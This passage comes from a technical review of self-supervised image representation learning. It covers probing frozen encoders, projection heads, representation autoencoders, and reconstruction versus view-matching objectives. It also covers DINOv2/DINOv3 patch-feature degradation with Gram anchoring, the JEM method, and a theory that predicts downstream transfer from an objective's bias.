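*Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a probe instead of visual inspection. The researchers applied 30 transformations to ImageNet photographs, including blur, noise, hue shifts and artistic styles, and trained a probe with one hidden layer to identify the transformation from the frozen representation. The probe was right 97.7% of the time with a masked autoencoder and 93.1% with SimCLR, compared with about 3% for guessing. SimCLR's representation was fairly insensitive to hue, saturation and brightness, but it still contained information about blur, even though blur was among its training augmentations. A single hidden layer could also support identifying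 both the transformation and the object without reducing accuracy on either task.

### The projection head

Chen and colleagues showed, using rotation, that the invariance the loss rewards appears mainly in the projection head. They also found that the layer before the head was more than 10 points better than the head's output for later classification. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) reports a gain of up to 30 points on ImageNet from removing the head.

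A linear head shows how this can happen. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, writes the head as $h(z)=Wz$ and leaves out normalisation, so that the similarity between two views becomes

$$h(z_1)^\top h(z_2)=z_1^\top W^\top W z_2$$

Suppose colour corresponds to a direction $v$ in the representation, and the head has learned weights for which $Wv=0$. Adding any amount of $v$ to $z$ then leaves the loss unchanged. Training gives no reason to remove colour from $z$ either. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the head's output, the gradient at $z$ is $W^\top g$, and its component along $v$ is

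$$v^\top W^\top g=(Wv)^\top g=0$$

For a nonlinear head, the matrix of its derivatives at $z$ takes the place of $W$, so the directions the head ignores can differ from one image to another. Chaudhry proves that such heads can adapt to curved paths in ways that no single matrix can, under assumptions that include the head learning faster than the encoder.

This explains how colour can survive a loss that favours dropping it, but it doesn't show that the representation will contain colour in the first place. Once the head ignores colour, the loss neither protects nor removes it, so colour has to come from the architecture and the early stages of training. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) reconstructed images from features at different points in the network, and the layer before the head gave the best reconstructions. Features from a network trained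 without a head, like the head's own output, preserved only what was most useful for telling images apart.

The layer where a property is easiest to read also depends on the property. In the 2022 study, Bordes and colleagues rendered three-dimensional objects on a floor under a spotlight and controlled the object's rotation, the floor's hue, and the hue and position of the light. They fitted a linear regression to each layer of a network trained with SimCLR. Rotation was easiest to read from the network's last block, and the light's hue from the block before it. Both were harder to read from the head.

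Training with labels had a similar effect. In a network trained to predict rotation, rotation was easiest to read from the final layer, but the position of the light was easiest to read three to five layers earlier. The last layers seem to specialise in whatever the loss measures. In line with this, removing the head mattered less when the views used in pretraining suited the later task.

*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) treats the filtering as the head's purpose. It derives upper and lower bounds on downstream performance, concludes that a good head should remove information that is irrelevant to the contrastive objective, and reports consistent gains from regularising heads to do so.

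The projection head may not delete all the information that is hard to read from its output. Rashtchian and colleagues probed SimCLR's representation after the head had projected it to 128 numbers. A probe with a hidden layer recovered some details of the transformations that a linear probe missed. But Chen and colleagues also used nonlinear classifiers to test for rotation, and they found almost no information about it.

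There is also a middle case, in which training weakens a feature without removing it. Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023), in *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*, show that the contrastive loss either expands or shrinks the direction that carries the signal, depending on such things as the strength of the augmentation and the temperature. Suppose a feature with variance 1 has been multiplied by $s$, and a linear regression with a penalty of 0.01 per photograph tries to recover it. The best weight recovers a share

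$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+0.01}$$

of the original value. That is 99% for $s=1$, 50% for $s=0.1$ and 1% for $s=0.01$. In the last case the probe would suggest that the feature is gone, yet multiplying the vector by 100 beforehand would restore the 99%.

### Decoders for frozen encoders

Recent work on image generators has tested at large scale what frozen encoders retain. Most image generators learn to produce images in a compressed form created by an autoencoder. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a frozen pretrained one and trained only a decoder to restore the image.

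They measured reconstruction with rFID, which compares the statistics of the restored images with those of the originals; lower is better. The last row of the table is SD-VAE, the widely used autoencoder they wanted to replace.

| Encoder | How it was trained | rFID | Linear probe on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | Masked reconstruction | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2-B | Matching images with text | 0.53 | 79.1% |
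| DINOv2-B | Matching views and predicting masked patches in latent space | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SD-VAE | Reconstruction from a heavily compressed code | 0.62 | 8.0% |

The masked autoencoder reconstructed images better than the other three encoders, but it was the worst of the three pretrained encoders at classifying them. All three still beat SD-VAE on both measures, which contradicts a common belief that encoders trained to capture meaning can't support faithful reconstruction. The size of their representations helps explain why they retain so much. DINOv2-B's patch vectors hold 196,608 numbers, as many as a 256 by 256 pixel color image, while SD-VAE's code has 4,096.

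The scores also depended on the decoder. With the same frozen DINOv2-B, rFID fell from 0.58 with a small decoder to 0.49 with a large one. So the small decoder caused some of the error that seemed to come from information missing in the encoder's output.

An rFID score says little about whether the details of any one image are right. Zheng and colleagues' decoder was trained partly with an adversarial loss, which rewards images that look real, so it can replace lost brick texture with plausible brick texture. A stricter measure is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares each restored image with its original pixel by pixel:

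$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $R$ is the range of pixel values and MSE is the mean squared error.

The original method does much worse on this measure. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a PSNR of 18.93 decibels for it, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the full pixel range. They then summed the outputs of several of the 24 layers in DINOv3-L, a frozen encoder, instead of using only the last layer's output. The sum is no larger than a single layer's output.

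| Input to the decoder | PSNR | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (original method) | 18.93 | 0.60 |
| Last 7 layers of DINOv3-L | 22.57 | 0.29 |
| Last 23 layers of DINOv3-L | 27.03 | 0.18 |
| Last 23 layers, with more training data for the decoder | 29.13 | 0.16 |

Using 23 layers reduced the typical error to about 4.5% of the range, and adding training data reduced it to about 3.5%. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, at 85.39% with the last layer of DINOv3-L and 85.24% with the sum of 23 layers. Much of the detail that the last layer seemed to have lost was therefore still in the frozen network. This is weak evidence about the objective because early layers have done little processing and would probably retain such detail under many objectives.

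The last layer mainly lacks fine texture and geometry. Singh and colleagues link this to flicker in predicted video, where the number of windows on a building could change from one frame to the next. Their version, which combined layers, kept such details more stable. Some error remains even in the best reconstructions, but it fell when only the decoder's training data changed, so it can't all be due to information missing from the encoder.

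Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, show that information can seem to be missing from features because of how the decoder was trained. A decoder trained on the average of 23 DINOv3-L layers lost up to 3 decibels of reconstruction quality when they left out a single early layer. A decoder trained on averages of randomly chosen layers lost less than 0.5 decibels in the same test, although the frozen features were identical. The first result therefore overstated how much detail was found only in that layer, though the five earliest layers still contributed most to reconstruction on average.

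They also changed the coordinates of the representation without changing what the decoder could restore from it. Reconstructions stayed identical, at 27.04 decibels, but an image generator trained in the new coordinates produced better images. Its FID, which is like rFID but measured on newly generated images, improved from 1.25 to 1.07. The same information can therefore be easier or harder for a generator to model, just as it can be for a linear probe to read.

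### Measurements that would separate the two

No single failed readout can establish deletion, but several measurements together could make it likely.

| Measurement | If the information is deleted | If it is hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper probes with more labelled data | Scores level off below what a network reaches from the photographs | Scores keep rising towards that level |
| Larger decoders with more training data | Error on the property levels off | Error keeps falling |
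| Distance between the vectors of two images that differ only in that property | No larger than for negligible changes, such as faint noise | Clearly larger |
| Images generated after altering the source photograph | The generated images don't follow the change | They follow it, given a strong enough generator |

The distance test is the only one that doesn't depend on training a probe. If the vectors for a car facing left and its mirror image differ no more than the vectors for two slightly noisy copies of the same photograph, no probe can reliably recover which way the car faces. Rendered scenes suit this test because a researcher can change one property and hold the rest fixed. The difference has to be compared with the noise separately in each direction of the representation, because a feature that training has shrunk can stand out from the noise in one direction and still add little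 to the total distance.

The probes and decoders should also receive every patch vector, with separate runs for each layer. Otherwise a result about one summary vector could be mistaken for a result about the whole encoder. Retraining the upper layers on stored outputs from the frozen lower layers would show at which layer a property stops being recoverable. Unlike fine-tuning the whole encoder, this gives the network no new access to the photographs.

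## When does each kind of objective win, and can one recipe combine them?

Deeper probes and larger decoders can recover some of the features that an encoder makes hard to read out, but a developer would rather pick an objective that keeps the useful features easy to read. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, derive a rule for choosing between reconstruction and grouping. They study linear encoders, for which they can solve each objective exactly and show how the best solution depends on the augmentations.

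### Ranking by size or by stability

In a simplified form of their model, each input is a list of independent features, some useful for the later task and the rest nuisances. An augmentation adds random noise to each feature. The encoder can output only as many numbers as there are useful features, so it has to leave something out.

Reconstruction here uses one noisy copy of the input and a linear decoder. Grouping compares the outputs for two noisy copies and keeps the output dimensions uncorrelated, each with an average square of 1.

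Let a feature have variance $v$, and let the augmentation add noise of variance $s$ to it. Each objective keeps the features with the highest scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: }\frac{v^2}{v+s}\qquad\qquad\text{grouping: }\frac{v}{v+s}$$

The noisy copy of the feature has variance $v+s$, so dividing it by $\sqrt{v+s}$ gives a number with variance 1, whose covariance with the original feature is $v/\sqrt{v+s}$. A decoder that receives only this number can reduce the reconstruction error by the square of that covariance, $v^2/(v+s)$. In the grouping case, two noisy copies of the same feature each have variance $v+s$, so their correlation is $v/(v+s)$, which is the stability score from the spectral account of grouping.

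The reconstruction score is the stability score multiplied by the feature's variance. Reconstruction therefore favours high-variance features, much as principal component analysis does, while grouping favours features that survive the augmentation, whatever their variance.

If the augmentation adds the same amount of noise to every feature, both scores rise with $v$, so both objectives keep the largest features. They can disagree only when the augmentation adds more noise to some features than to others.

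### A useful feature and some fog

Suppose the useful feature has variance 1 and the augmentations add noise of variance 0.1 to it. It scores $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, under both objectives. The photographs also contain a nuisance with variance 9, such as fog of varying thickness, which the usual augmentations don't change. The fog scores 9 under reconstruction and 1 under grouping, so if the encoder can output only one number, it keeps the fog and drops the useful feature under either objective.

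A developer can fix this with an augmentation that imitates the nuisance, for instance by adding artificial fog. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the imitation, so that it adds noise of variance $9\alpha^2$. The fog's scores become

$$\text{reconstruction: }\frac{81}{9+9\alpha^2}=\frac{9}{1+\alpha^2}\qquad\qquad\text{grouping: }\frac{9}{9+9\alpha^2}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha^2}$$

Reconstruction drops the fog when the fog's score falls below 0.91, which requires $\alpha^2$ above 8.9. Grouping drops it when $\alpha^2$ is above only 0.1. The variance of the artificial fog therefore has to reach about 80 for reconstruction, almost nine times that of the real fog, and 0.9 for grouping.

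If the nuisance has variance 0.01, like faint sensor noise, reconstruction gives it a score of at most 0.01 and drops it even if no augmentation imitates it. Grouping still drops it only when $\alpha^2$ is above 0.1, because the variance cancels out of the grouping score. A grouping objective will therefore keep even a barely visible nuisance if the augmentations never change it.

| Variance of the nuisance | Squared strength that reconstruction needs | Squared strength that grouping needs |
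|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.1 |

With one useful feature, grouping has the easier requirement when the nuisance has more variance than that feature, and reconstruction does when the nuisance has less. The two requirements are equal when the variances match. With several useful features, the point where the easier objective changes depends on the useful feature that scores lowest under each objective.

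These thresholds hold even with unlimited data, because more photographs improve the estimate of how large and stable the fog is but do not make it smaller or less stable. With enough labeled examples, by contrast, a linear model learns to ignore the fog whatever the augmentations are, because the same label appears with many thicknesses of fog. Without labels, only the augmentations indicate that the fog is irrelevant.

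Van Assel and colleagues confirmed the predictions using linear models on handwritten digits with weak or strong added noise, and on other data including gene activity in single cells. They also trained VICReg on small photographs covered in heavy fog. Its clusters for different classes became much less distinct, while those of a network trained with labels degraded less. Adding light fog to the augmentations separated VICReg's clusters again.

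The rule depends on the size of the nuisances, which is usually unknown. Van Assel and colleagues recommend grouping in that case, because a large nuisance does more damage than a small one. Their model of reconstruction also adds noise, whereas a masked autoencoder hides patches completely. Masking protects an encoder from nuisances like the flickering television pixel, but not from fog, because fog covers many patches and the visible ones help predict the hidden ones.

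### Corrupted photographs

To test the rule on deep networks, Van Assel and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs with pixelation, random noise or zoom blur, at severities from 1 to 5. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent at the mildest and most severe levels. The last column gives the average drop relative to the mildest level.

| Method | Network | Pixelation | Noise | Zoom blur | Average fall |
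|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Vision transformer | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |
| DINO | Vision transformer | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | ResNet | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |

The masked autoencoder lost more than twice as much accuracy as either view-matching method, which fits the rule for strong nuisances. BYOL uses a different architecture, so MAE and DINO are the cleaner comparison, but even they differ in more than their training loss. View-matching recipes blur and recolour images, which imitates some of these corruptions, and a linear probe tends to understate the information in a masked autoencoder's representation. The test also doesn't check the other half of the rule, that reconstruction does better when nuisances are weak.

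Fine surface detail may get in the way of identifying an object but still help in estimating its distance, which is one possible reason Pixio beat DINOv3 on depth.

### Adding the losses together

A developer who expects both kinds of task might train on both objectives. In the linear model, the effect is easy to calculate. Let reconstruction error have a share $b$ of the total loss, and let half the average squared difference between two copies' outputs have the remaining $1-b$. Under the same constraint on the outputs, a feature's score is the weighted average of its two scores:

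$$b\,\frac{v^2}{v+s}+(1-b)\,\frac{v}{v+s}$$

When the fog has variance 9 and the imitation has strength $\alpha^2=1$, the fog scores 4.5 under reconstruction and 0.5 under grouping, while the useful feature scores 0.91 under both. An encoder with one output keeps the useful feature if $b$ is below about 0.10 and the fog if $b$ is higher. An encoder with two outputs keeps both for any $b$, so in this example the objectives conflict only when the encoder lacks room for both.

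A vision transformer has a lot of room, and it already keeps its patch vectors separate from the class token, which summarises the image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, used this separation to combine grouping with latent prediction. The method works as follows:

1. It makes two augmented views of a photograph and hides some of the patches in each. The student network receives the masked views, and the teacher, its slowly updated copy, receives the complete ones.
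2. A projection head turns each output vector into probabilities over 8,192 learned categories.
3. The student learns to match its class token for one view to the teacher's class token for the other. This is the DINO loss.
4. For each hidden patch, the student also learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the same patch in the same view. This is latent prediction.

The total loss for one pair of views is

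$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k\;-\;\sum_{j\in\Omega}\sum_k q_{jk}\log p_{jk}$$

where $q$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's, $k$ for a category and $\Omega$ for the set of hidden patches. Zhou and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with each loss separately and with both, and measured ImageNet accuracy.

| Training loss | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
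|---|---|---|---|
| Class token only (DINO) | 67.9% | 72.5% | 80.6% |
| Hidden patches only | 9.5% | 29.8% | 79.4% |
| Both (iBOT) | 69.1% | 74.2% | 81.5% |
| Class token, plus hidden patches with targets from DALL-E's image encoder | 48.0% | 62.7% | 81.2% |

The patch loss did poorly on its own because its targets come from the teacher, and without the class-token loss the teacher had learned little about objects. Adding the patch loss to the class-token loss improved all three scores. But the patch loss did harm when its targets were poor. Using targets from DALL-E's encoder, which Zhou and colleagues found to capture mostly low-level detail, lowered the combined network's nearest-neighbour score by about 20 points.

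Patch features gained more than the class token. With a larger network, a linear readout of iBOT's patch features scored 38.3 on ADE20K, a benchmark for labelling every pixel of a scene, compared with 34.5 for DINO.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, scaled this recipe to 1.1 billion parameters and 142 million images. In their test, adding the patch loss raised the ADE20K segmentation score from 44.2 to 47.1 and ImageNet accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%, and lowered the Oxford landmark retrieval score only slightly, from 64.3 to 63.9. Adding a term that spreads the features of a batch apart raised the retrieval score from 55.6 to 63.9. Zhou and colleagues had got slightly better results when both losses shared one projection head, but Oquab and colleagues found that separate heads worked better at scale.

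### DINOv3 and the drift of patch features

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters with the same mix of losses for a million steps, mostly on a curated set of 1.7 billion images. The class token's ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but segmentation performance from the patch features began to decline after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level.

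Siméoni and colleagues found that at 200,000 steps, a patch's vector resembled those of other patches on the same part of the scene. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled those of many unrelated patches. Over the same period, patch vectors grew more similar to the class token. They describe the balance between the two losses as unstable, with the image-level loss coming to dominate.

They responded with a further loss, Gram anchoring. It takes an earlier copy of the network whose patches still behave well, and compares the similarities between patches in the two networks:

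$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\big\|X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\big\|_F^2$$

$X_S$ holds the student's patch vectors for one image, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the earlier copy's. Each entry of $X_SX_S^\top$ is the cosine similarity of two patches. Suppose a patch on the car's door and a patch of wall have a similarity of 0.1 in the earlier copy. If later training raises this to 0.5, each of the pair's two entries in the matrix adds $(0.5-0.1)^2=0.16$ to the loss.

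Rotating all the student's vectors together by a matrix $R$ does not change the loss, since $(X_SR)(X_SR)^\top=X_SX_S^\top$. The student can therefore keep changing what its vectors encode, as long as the similarities between them stay the same.

Siméoni and colleagues switched the loss on after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The table compares choices of anchor.

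| Anchor | ImageNet, linear probe | ADE20K segmentation | Indoor depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Copy from step 200,000 | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| The same copy, given images at twice the resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Copy from step 100,000, also at twice the resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Gaining 5.4 points in segmentation while losing 0.2 points in classification is strong evidence that one network can do well at both. But when the researchers later trained on larger images, dense performance fell significantly unless they kept the Gram loss. A checkpoint from step 1,000,000 was a poor anchor because its patch features had already degraded.

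Smaller networks that learned from the finished DINOv3 model, a fixed teacher, did not degrade this way and needed no anchor. This suggests that the degradation depends partly on the teacher changing along with its student.

Others have since adopted the whole procedure. *HERO* (2026) describes a model for microscope images of tissue that trains on the DINO and iBOT losses, then for another 20,000 steps with Gram anchoring to a copy of itself saved before the degradation began.

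### Where the degradation comes from

The degradation also occurs without a combined loss. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports it in many leading methods, including MoCo v3 and DINO, which have no loss on hidden patches. The paper attributes it to patch vectors collapsing into fewer dimensions in MoCo v3, and to classes becoming harder to separate in DINO. Adding a patch loss therefore didn't create the conflict, although it didn't prevent it in DINOv3.

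Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, point to how the class token collects its information. In the last layer it takes a weighted sum of patch values,

$$z=\sum_j \pi_j v_j$$

where the attention weights $\pi_j$ add up to 1. If $g$ is the gradient of the image-level loss at $z$, patch $i$ receives $\pi_i g$ by this route. A patch with 0.1% of the attention gets a signal 50 times weaker than one with 5%. Attention goes mostly to a few telling patches, such as a cat's eyes and mouth. In a DINOv2-style network, segmentation errors were most common in the patches with the least attention, such as the wheels of a bus.

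Dai and colleagues give every hidden patch some of this signal directly by mixing 10% of the teacher's class-token probabilities into the patch's target. This improved on the equivalent DINOv2 training in seven evaluations, including segmentation, depth and classification.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, recommend nearly the opposite. They find that patches read class information directly from the class token through attention, and that uninformative background patches often store it. Restricting this attention consistently improved dense results in networks with the problem. They could also repair networks that were already trained.

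Both findings can hold if the problem is which patches carry the class information. In an image of a bus, the wheels may receive too little of it and the sky too much. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It keeps every patch connected to every other but replaces the usual attention formula with a sparser one. All three remedies change either how information moves between tokens or what the targets contain, and none needs an added loss to keep the patch features stable.

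However, better segmentation is ambiguous evidence that a network keeps local detail. Segmentation gives every patch of a building the same label, so a network can score well by representing those patches similarly, even if it loses the difference between a window and a wall.

### What the patch loss does to local detail

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*. They trained vision transformers of four sizes on ImageNet, with the DINO loss alone and with the iBOT patch loss added, and kept the other settings the same within each size. The table shows how many points each score changed when they added the patch loss.

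| Task | ViT-Small | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | ViT-Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object, nearest neighbours | +0.39 | +0.60 | +1.08 | +3.65 |
| Segmentation by category | +2.89 | +2.27 | +7.70 | +9.07 |
| Object detection | +1.08 | +1.66 | +9.38 | +10.05 |
| Finding the same Oxford landmark | −1.31 | −0.95 | −0.91 | +0.02 |
| Tracking one object through a video | −0.80 | −6.30 | +0.20 | +0.40 |

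Scores on tasks that depend on categories improved at every model size. Scores on tasks that depend on telling similar things apart mostly fell slightly or stayed level, but ViT-Base got much worse at tracking. In some videos, it mixed up two dogs when they overlapped. Each figure comes from a single pair of training runs, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

Weng and colleagues then measured two kinds of local information. To test matching, they cut out a tenth of a photograph, enlarged it and checked whether each patch of the enlarged piece was most similar to a patch from the corresponding part of the original. To test appearance, they fitted a linear regression to predict a patch's colours, edges and texture from its vector.

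In the two smaller networks, the patch loss lowered matching accuracy by 11.8 and 16.9 points but left appearance about as readable as before. In the two larger ones, it improved matching by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but all the measures of appearance got worse in the last layer. The regression is linear, so the appearance information may still be present in a form that is harder to read linearly.

Gram anchoring recovered only part of what had been lost. The researchers tried two anchors, one from the combined training and one from a network trained with DINO alone. For ViT-Base, matching accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with the combined anchor and to 40.8% with the DINO anchor, close to the roughly 41.7% reached without the patch loss. For ViT-Large, the DINO anchor lowered matching accuracy but made appearance easier to read from the representation, though still harder than without the patch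 loss.

An anchor can preserve only the similarities it already has, and one taken from the combined training has already lost some detail. Matching across views also requires patches to stay recognisable when their surroundings change, but the Gram loss compares patches only within one view.

On this evidence, combining the training losses balances the conflict between them without removing it. The trade-off can be very favourable, as DINOv3 showed, but the gains in category tasks come with declines elsewhere that the usual benchmarks barely measure. Weng and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, for 300 passes, so it is still unclear how large these declines are in models trained on billions of images.

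### One patch loss in place of two

Other 2026 work still hides patches but changes the masks or the targets. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) questions random masking because patches on the edges of objects carry structure that their neighbours do not reveal. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) replaces pixel or final-layer targets with vectors from several hidden layers. This can help both masked autoencoders and I-JEPA, but only with suitable masks.

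In *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026) dropped the image-level loss and the class token. Their method, JEM, makes overlapping crops of a photograph, recolours each separately and hides patches in most of the student's crops. The student learns to match the teacher's output for every patch that both crops contain, visible or hidden. JEM is therefore a grouping objective for patches, with latent prediction as a special case.

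Two more terms prevent collapse. One keeps each patch's predicted categories confident for a single image but varied across images. The other keeps the similarities between patches in the teacher's earlier layers recoverable from the student's final output.

Removing parts of the method showed how much each contributes. The scores are ImageNet accuracy and ADE20K segmentation for a ViT-Large.

| Version | ImageNet | ADE20K |
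|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8% | 48.1 |
| No loss on hidden patches | 81.3% | 46.0 |
| No loss on visible patches | 70.8% | 28.1 |
| Same colour changes for both crops | 74.8% | 31.4 |
| No term for similarities in earlier layers | 82.3% | 48.0 |

Predicting hidden patches helped a little, but most of the gain came from matching visible ones. The separate colour changes mattered almost as much, which agrees with Van Assel and colleagues that augmentations must alter whatever the encoder should discard.

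The term for earlier layers made almost no difference at this size, but it mattered in a network of about a billion parameters. Without it, that network's patches grew steadily more alike after 250,000 steps, and the finished network scored 2.7 points lower on ADE20K. JEM has no class token, so the class token can't be the only cause of this degradation. The explanations from Dai et al. and Ma et al. may describe one of several ways that patches lose local detail.

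Seitzer and colleagues compared JEM with two other models at about 7 billion parameters. One was trained with the DINOv2 recipe on the same 140 million images, and the other was the published DINOv3. Panoptic segmentation means labelling every pixel with its category and the particular object it belongs to.

| Measure | DINOv2 recipe | JEM | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 87.7% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
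| ADE20K, segmentation by category | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.9 |
| ADE20K, panoptic segmentation | 17.9 | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Indoor depth error (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.297 | 0.278 |
| Outdoor depth error (lower is better) | 2.218 | 2.125 | 2.242 |

DINOv3 had about twelve times as many images, roughly twice the training and a final stage on larger images, so the results in its column are weak evidence about the losses themselves. The comparison with the DINOv2 recipe is fair, and there JEM scored 2.5 points higher on segmentation and 6 points higher on panoptic segmentation, but 0.8 points lower on classification. The classification gap was 1.3 points for the billion-parameter networks trained on the same images. A developer who mainly needs to classify photographs would still do slightly better with the class-token loss.

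## Can the bias of an objective predict downstream transfer?

Developers know whether JEM or the DINOv2 recipe is better at panoptic segmentation only because researchers trained both and compared them. If an objective's bias decides what a representation keeps, developers should be able to predict such results from the objective, its views and a description of the task. Predicting a ranking is a harder test than explaining it afterwards, because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any ranking.

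Luthra and colleagues come closest to a formula for predicting downstream transfer from an objective's bias. They start from the spectral account of grouping, in which an encoder keeps the features that change least between views, and calculate how much of a given task those features can express.

### How much of a task the kept features can express

Suppose a task has two equally common answers, written as $Y=+1$ and $Y=-1$, such as whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Let $\eta(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ be the average answer among all the photographs that could have produced the view $x$. It is near +1 if the view clearly shows a smile and 0 if the view gives no clue. The captured posterior energy of a representation $F$ is

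$$B(F)=\|\Pi_F\,\eta\|^2$$

where $\Pi_F\,\eta$ is the best approximation to $\eta$ that a weighted sum of the numbers in $F$ can give, and the double bars with the square mean the average squared value over all views. $B$ lies between 0 and 1. If the features average zero, $B$ is also the $R^2$ that a linear regression from $F$ to the answers would reach with unlimited data, so it measures usable information for a linear readout.

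The objective matters because it selects $F$. If pretraining keeps the $r$ most stable features $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_r$, then

$$B=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\beta_j^2,\qquad \beta_j=\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\,\psi_j(X)]$$

A task survives to the extent that its signal correlates with the stable features.

In the dogs and cars example, heavy recolouring gave category a stability score of 0.9 and colour a score of 0.2. Suppose the task is to name the original photograph's category or colour from a single view, and the augmentation alters each view independently. $B$ then equals the feature's stability score if the encoder keeps that feature, and 0 if it doesn't. An encoder with one output keeps only category, so $B=0.9$ for category and $B=0$ for colour. Adding a second output raises $B$ for colour only to 0.2, because a recoloured view shows the original colour about 72% of the time. A low $B$ can therefore mean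 that the augmentation, not the encoder, destroyed the information. Later tasks usually involve unaltered photographs, from which the same encoder might reveal colour much more reliably than it does from recoloured views.

### From captured energy to classification errors

For the next results, the features must be whitened, meaning that each has average 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. Since the classes are equally common, their average vectors are then $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\mu=\mathbb{E}[YF]$ and $\|\mu\|^2=B$. The gap between the averages is $2\sqrt{B}$. Along the line that joins them the total variance is 1. The separation of the two averages accounts for $B$ of this, which leaves an average variance of $1-B$ inside each class. Luthra and colleagues measure the spread along this line by adding the two classes' variances and dividing by the squared gap:

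$$\tilde V=\frac{2(1-B)}{4B}=\frac{1-B}{2B}$$

When $B$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the spread grows from 0.125 to 2 and the class averages go from four standard deviations apart to one, so the classes overlap heavily.

Variation in other directions can stay large. With 10 features and $B=0.8$, the same ratio computed over all directions is $(10-0.8)/1.6=5.75$, which would suggest badly scattered classes. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026), reports that the spread along class directions fell sharply during pretraining, even when the total variation inside classes stayed large. This held across several kinds of objective, including contrastive learning and masked prediction.

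The spread in turn limits how many mistakes a simple classifier can make. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the representations of $m$ labelled examples per class, then gives a new image the label of the closer average. Suppose for a moment that it knows the true averages, and that both classes have the same variance. It makes a mistake only if an image's representation falls past the midpoint, at least $\sqrt{B}$ from its class average in one direction. Cantelli's inequality says that a quantity with variance $v$ exceeds its average by $a$ or more with probability at most $v/(v+a^2)$. Here that is

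$$\frac{1-B}{(1-B)+B}=1-B$$

Estimating the averages from examples adds two more terms, and the full bound is

$$\text{error}\;\le\;1-B+\frac{r-B}{m}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}$$

For $B=0.9$, 10 features and 100 examples per class, the terms are 0.1, 0.091 and 0.0006, so the error is at most about 0.19.

The bound is loose because it has to cover every possible distribution. If each class were normally distributed, a classifier that knew the class means would misclassify about 0.1% of examples at $B=0.9$. With 10 examples per class instead of 100, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. It also rises with the number of features, so a whitened ResNet-50 representation with 2,048 features would need over 20,000 examples per class to bring the bound back to 0.19, far more than users of pretrained encoders usually have.

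### Forty questions about faces

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They balanced the two answers for every label and used five encoders. They trained two ResNet-50s on CelebA, one with VICReg and one with W-MSE, a similar method that whitens its outputs. The other three were public encoders trained on ImageNet with VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA.

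With a moderate number of features, $B$ for the same representation approached 1 on the easiest attributes, but its average over all 40 was clearly lower. Using $B$ estimated on one half of the data, the formula closely predicted the spread on the other half, over more than two orders of magnitude. The bound on errors held in every case tested.

These agreements are weaker evidence for the objective's role than they seem. The formula for the spread follows algebraically from whitening, and the researchers whitened the features themselves, so the first test mostly checks whether estimates from one sample hold in another. Estimating $B$ also requires labels, which a developer choosing an objective may not have.

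In a more direct test, the researchers used pairs of unlabelled views to find the most stable directions, then checked how much of each attribute's $B$ those directions alone could account for. For the ImageNet encoders, the median difference from the value for the full representation was below 0.05. For the two encoders trained on CelebA, the chosen directions filled nearly the whole space, so close agreement was inevitable. For I-JEPA, the pairs of views stood in for the masks used in its training. The results support the claim that what survives lies along stable directions. They don't show that anyone could list the surviving attributes before training, because the researchers found the stable directions in the output of trained encoders. Such a prediction would require finding the stable features of the photographs themselves.

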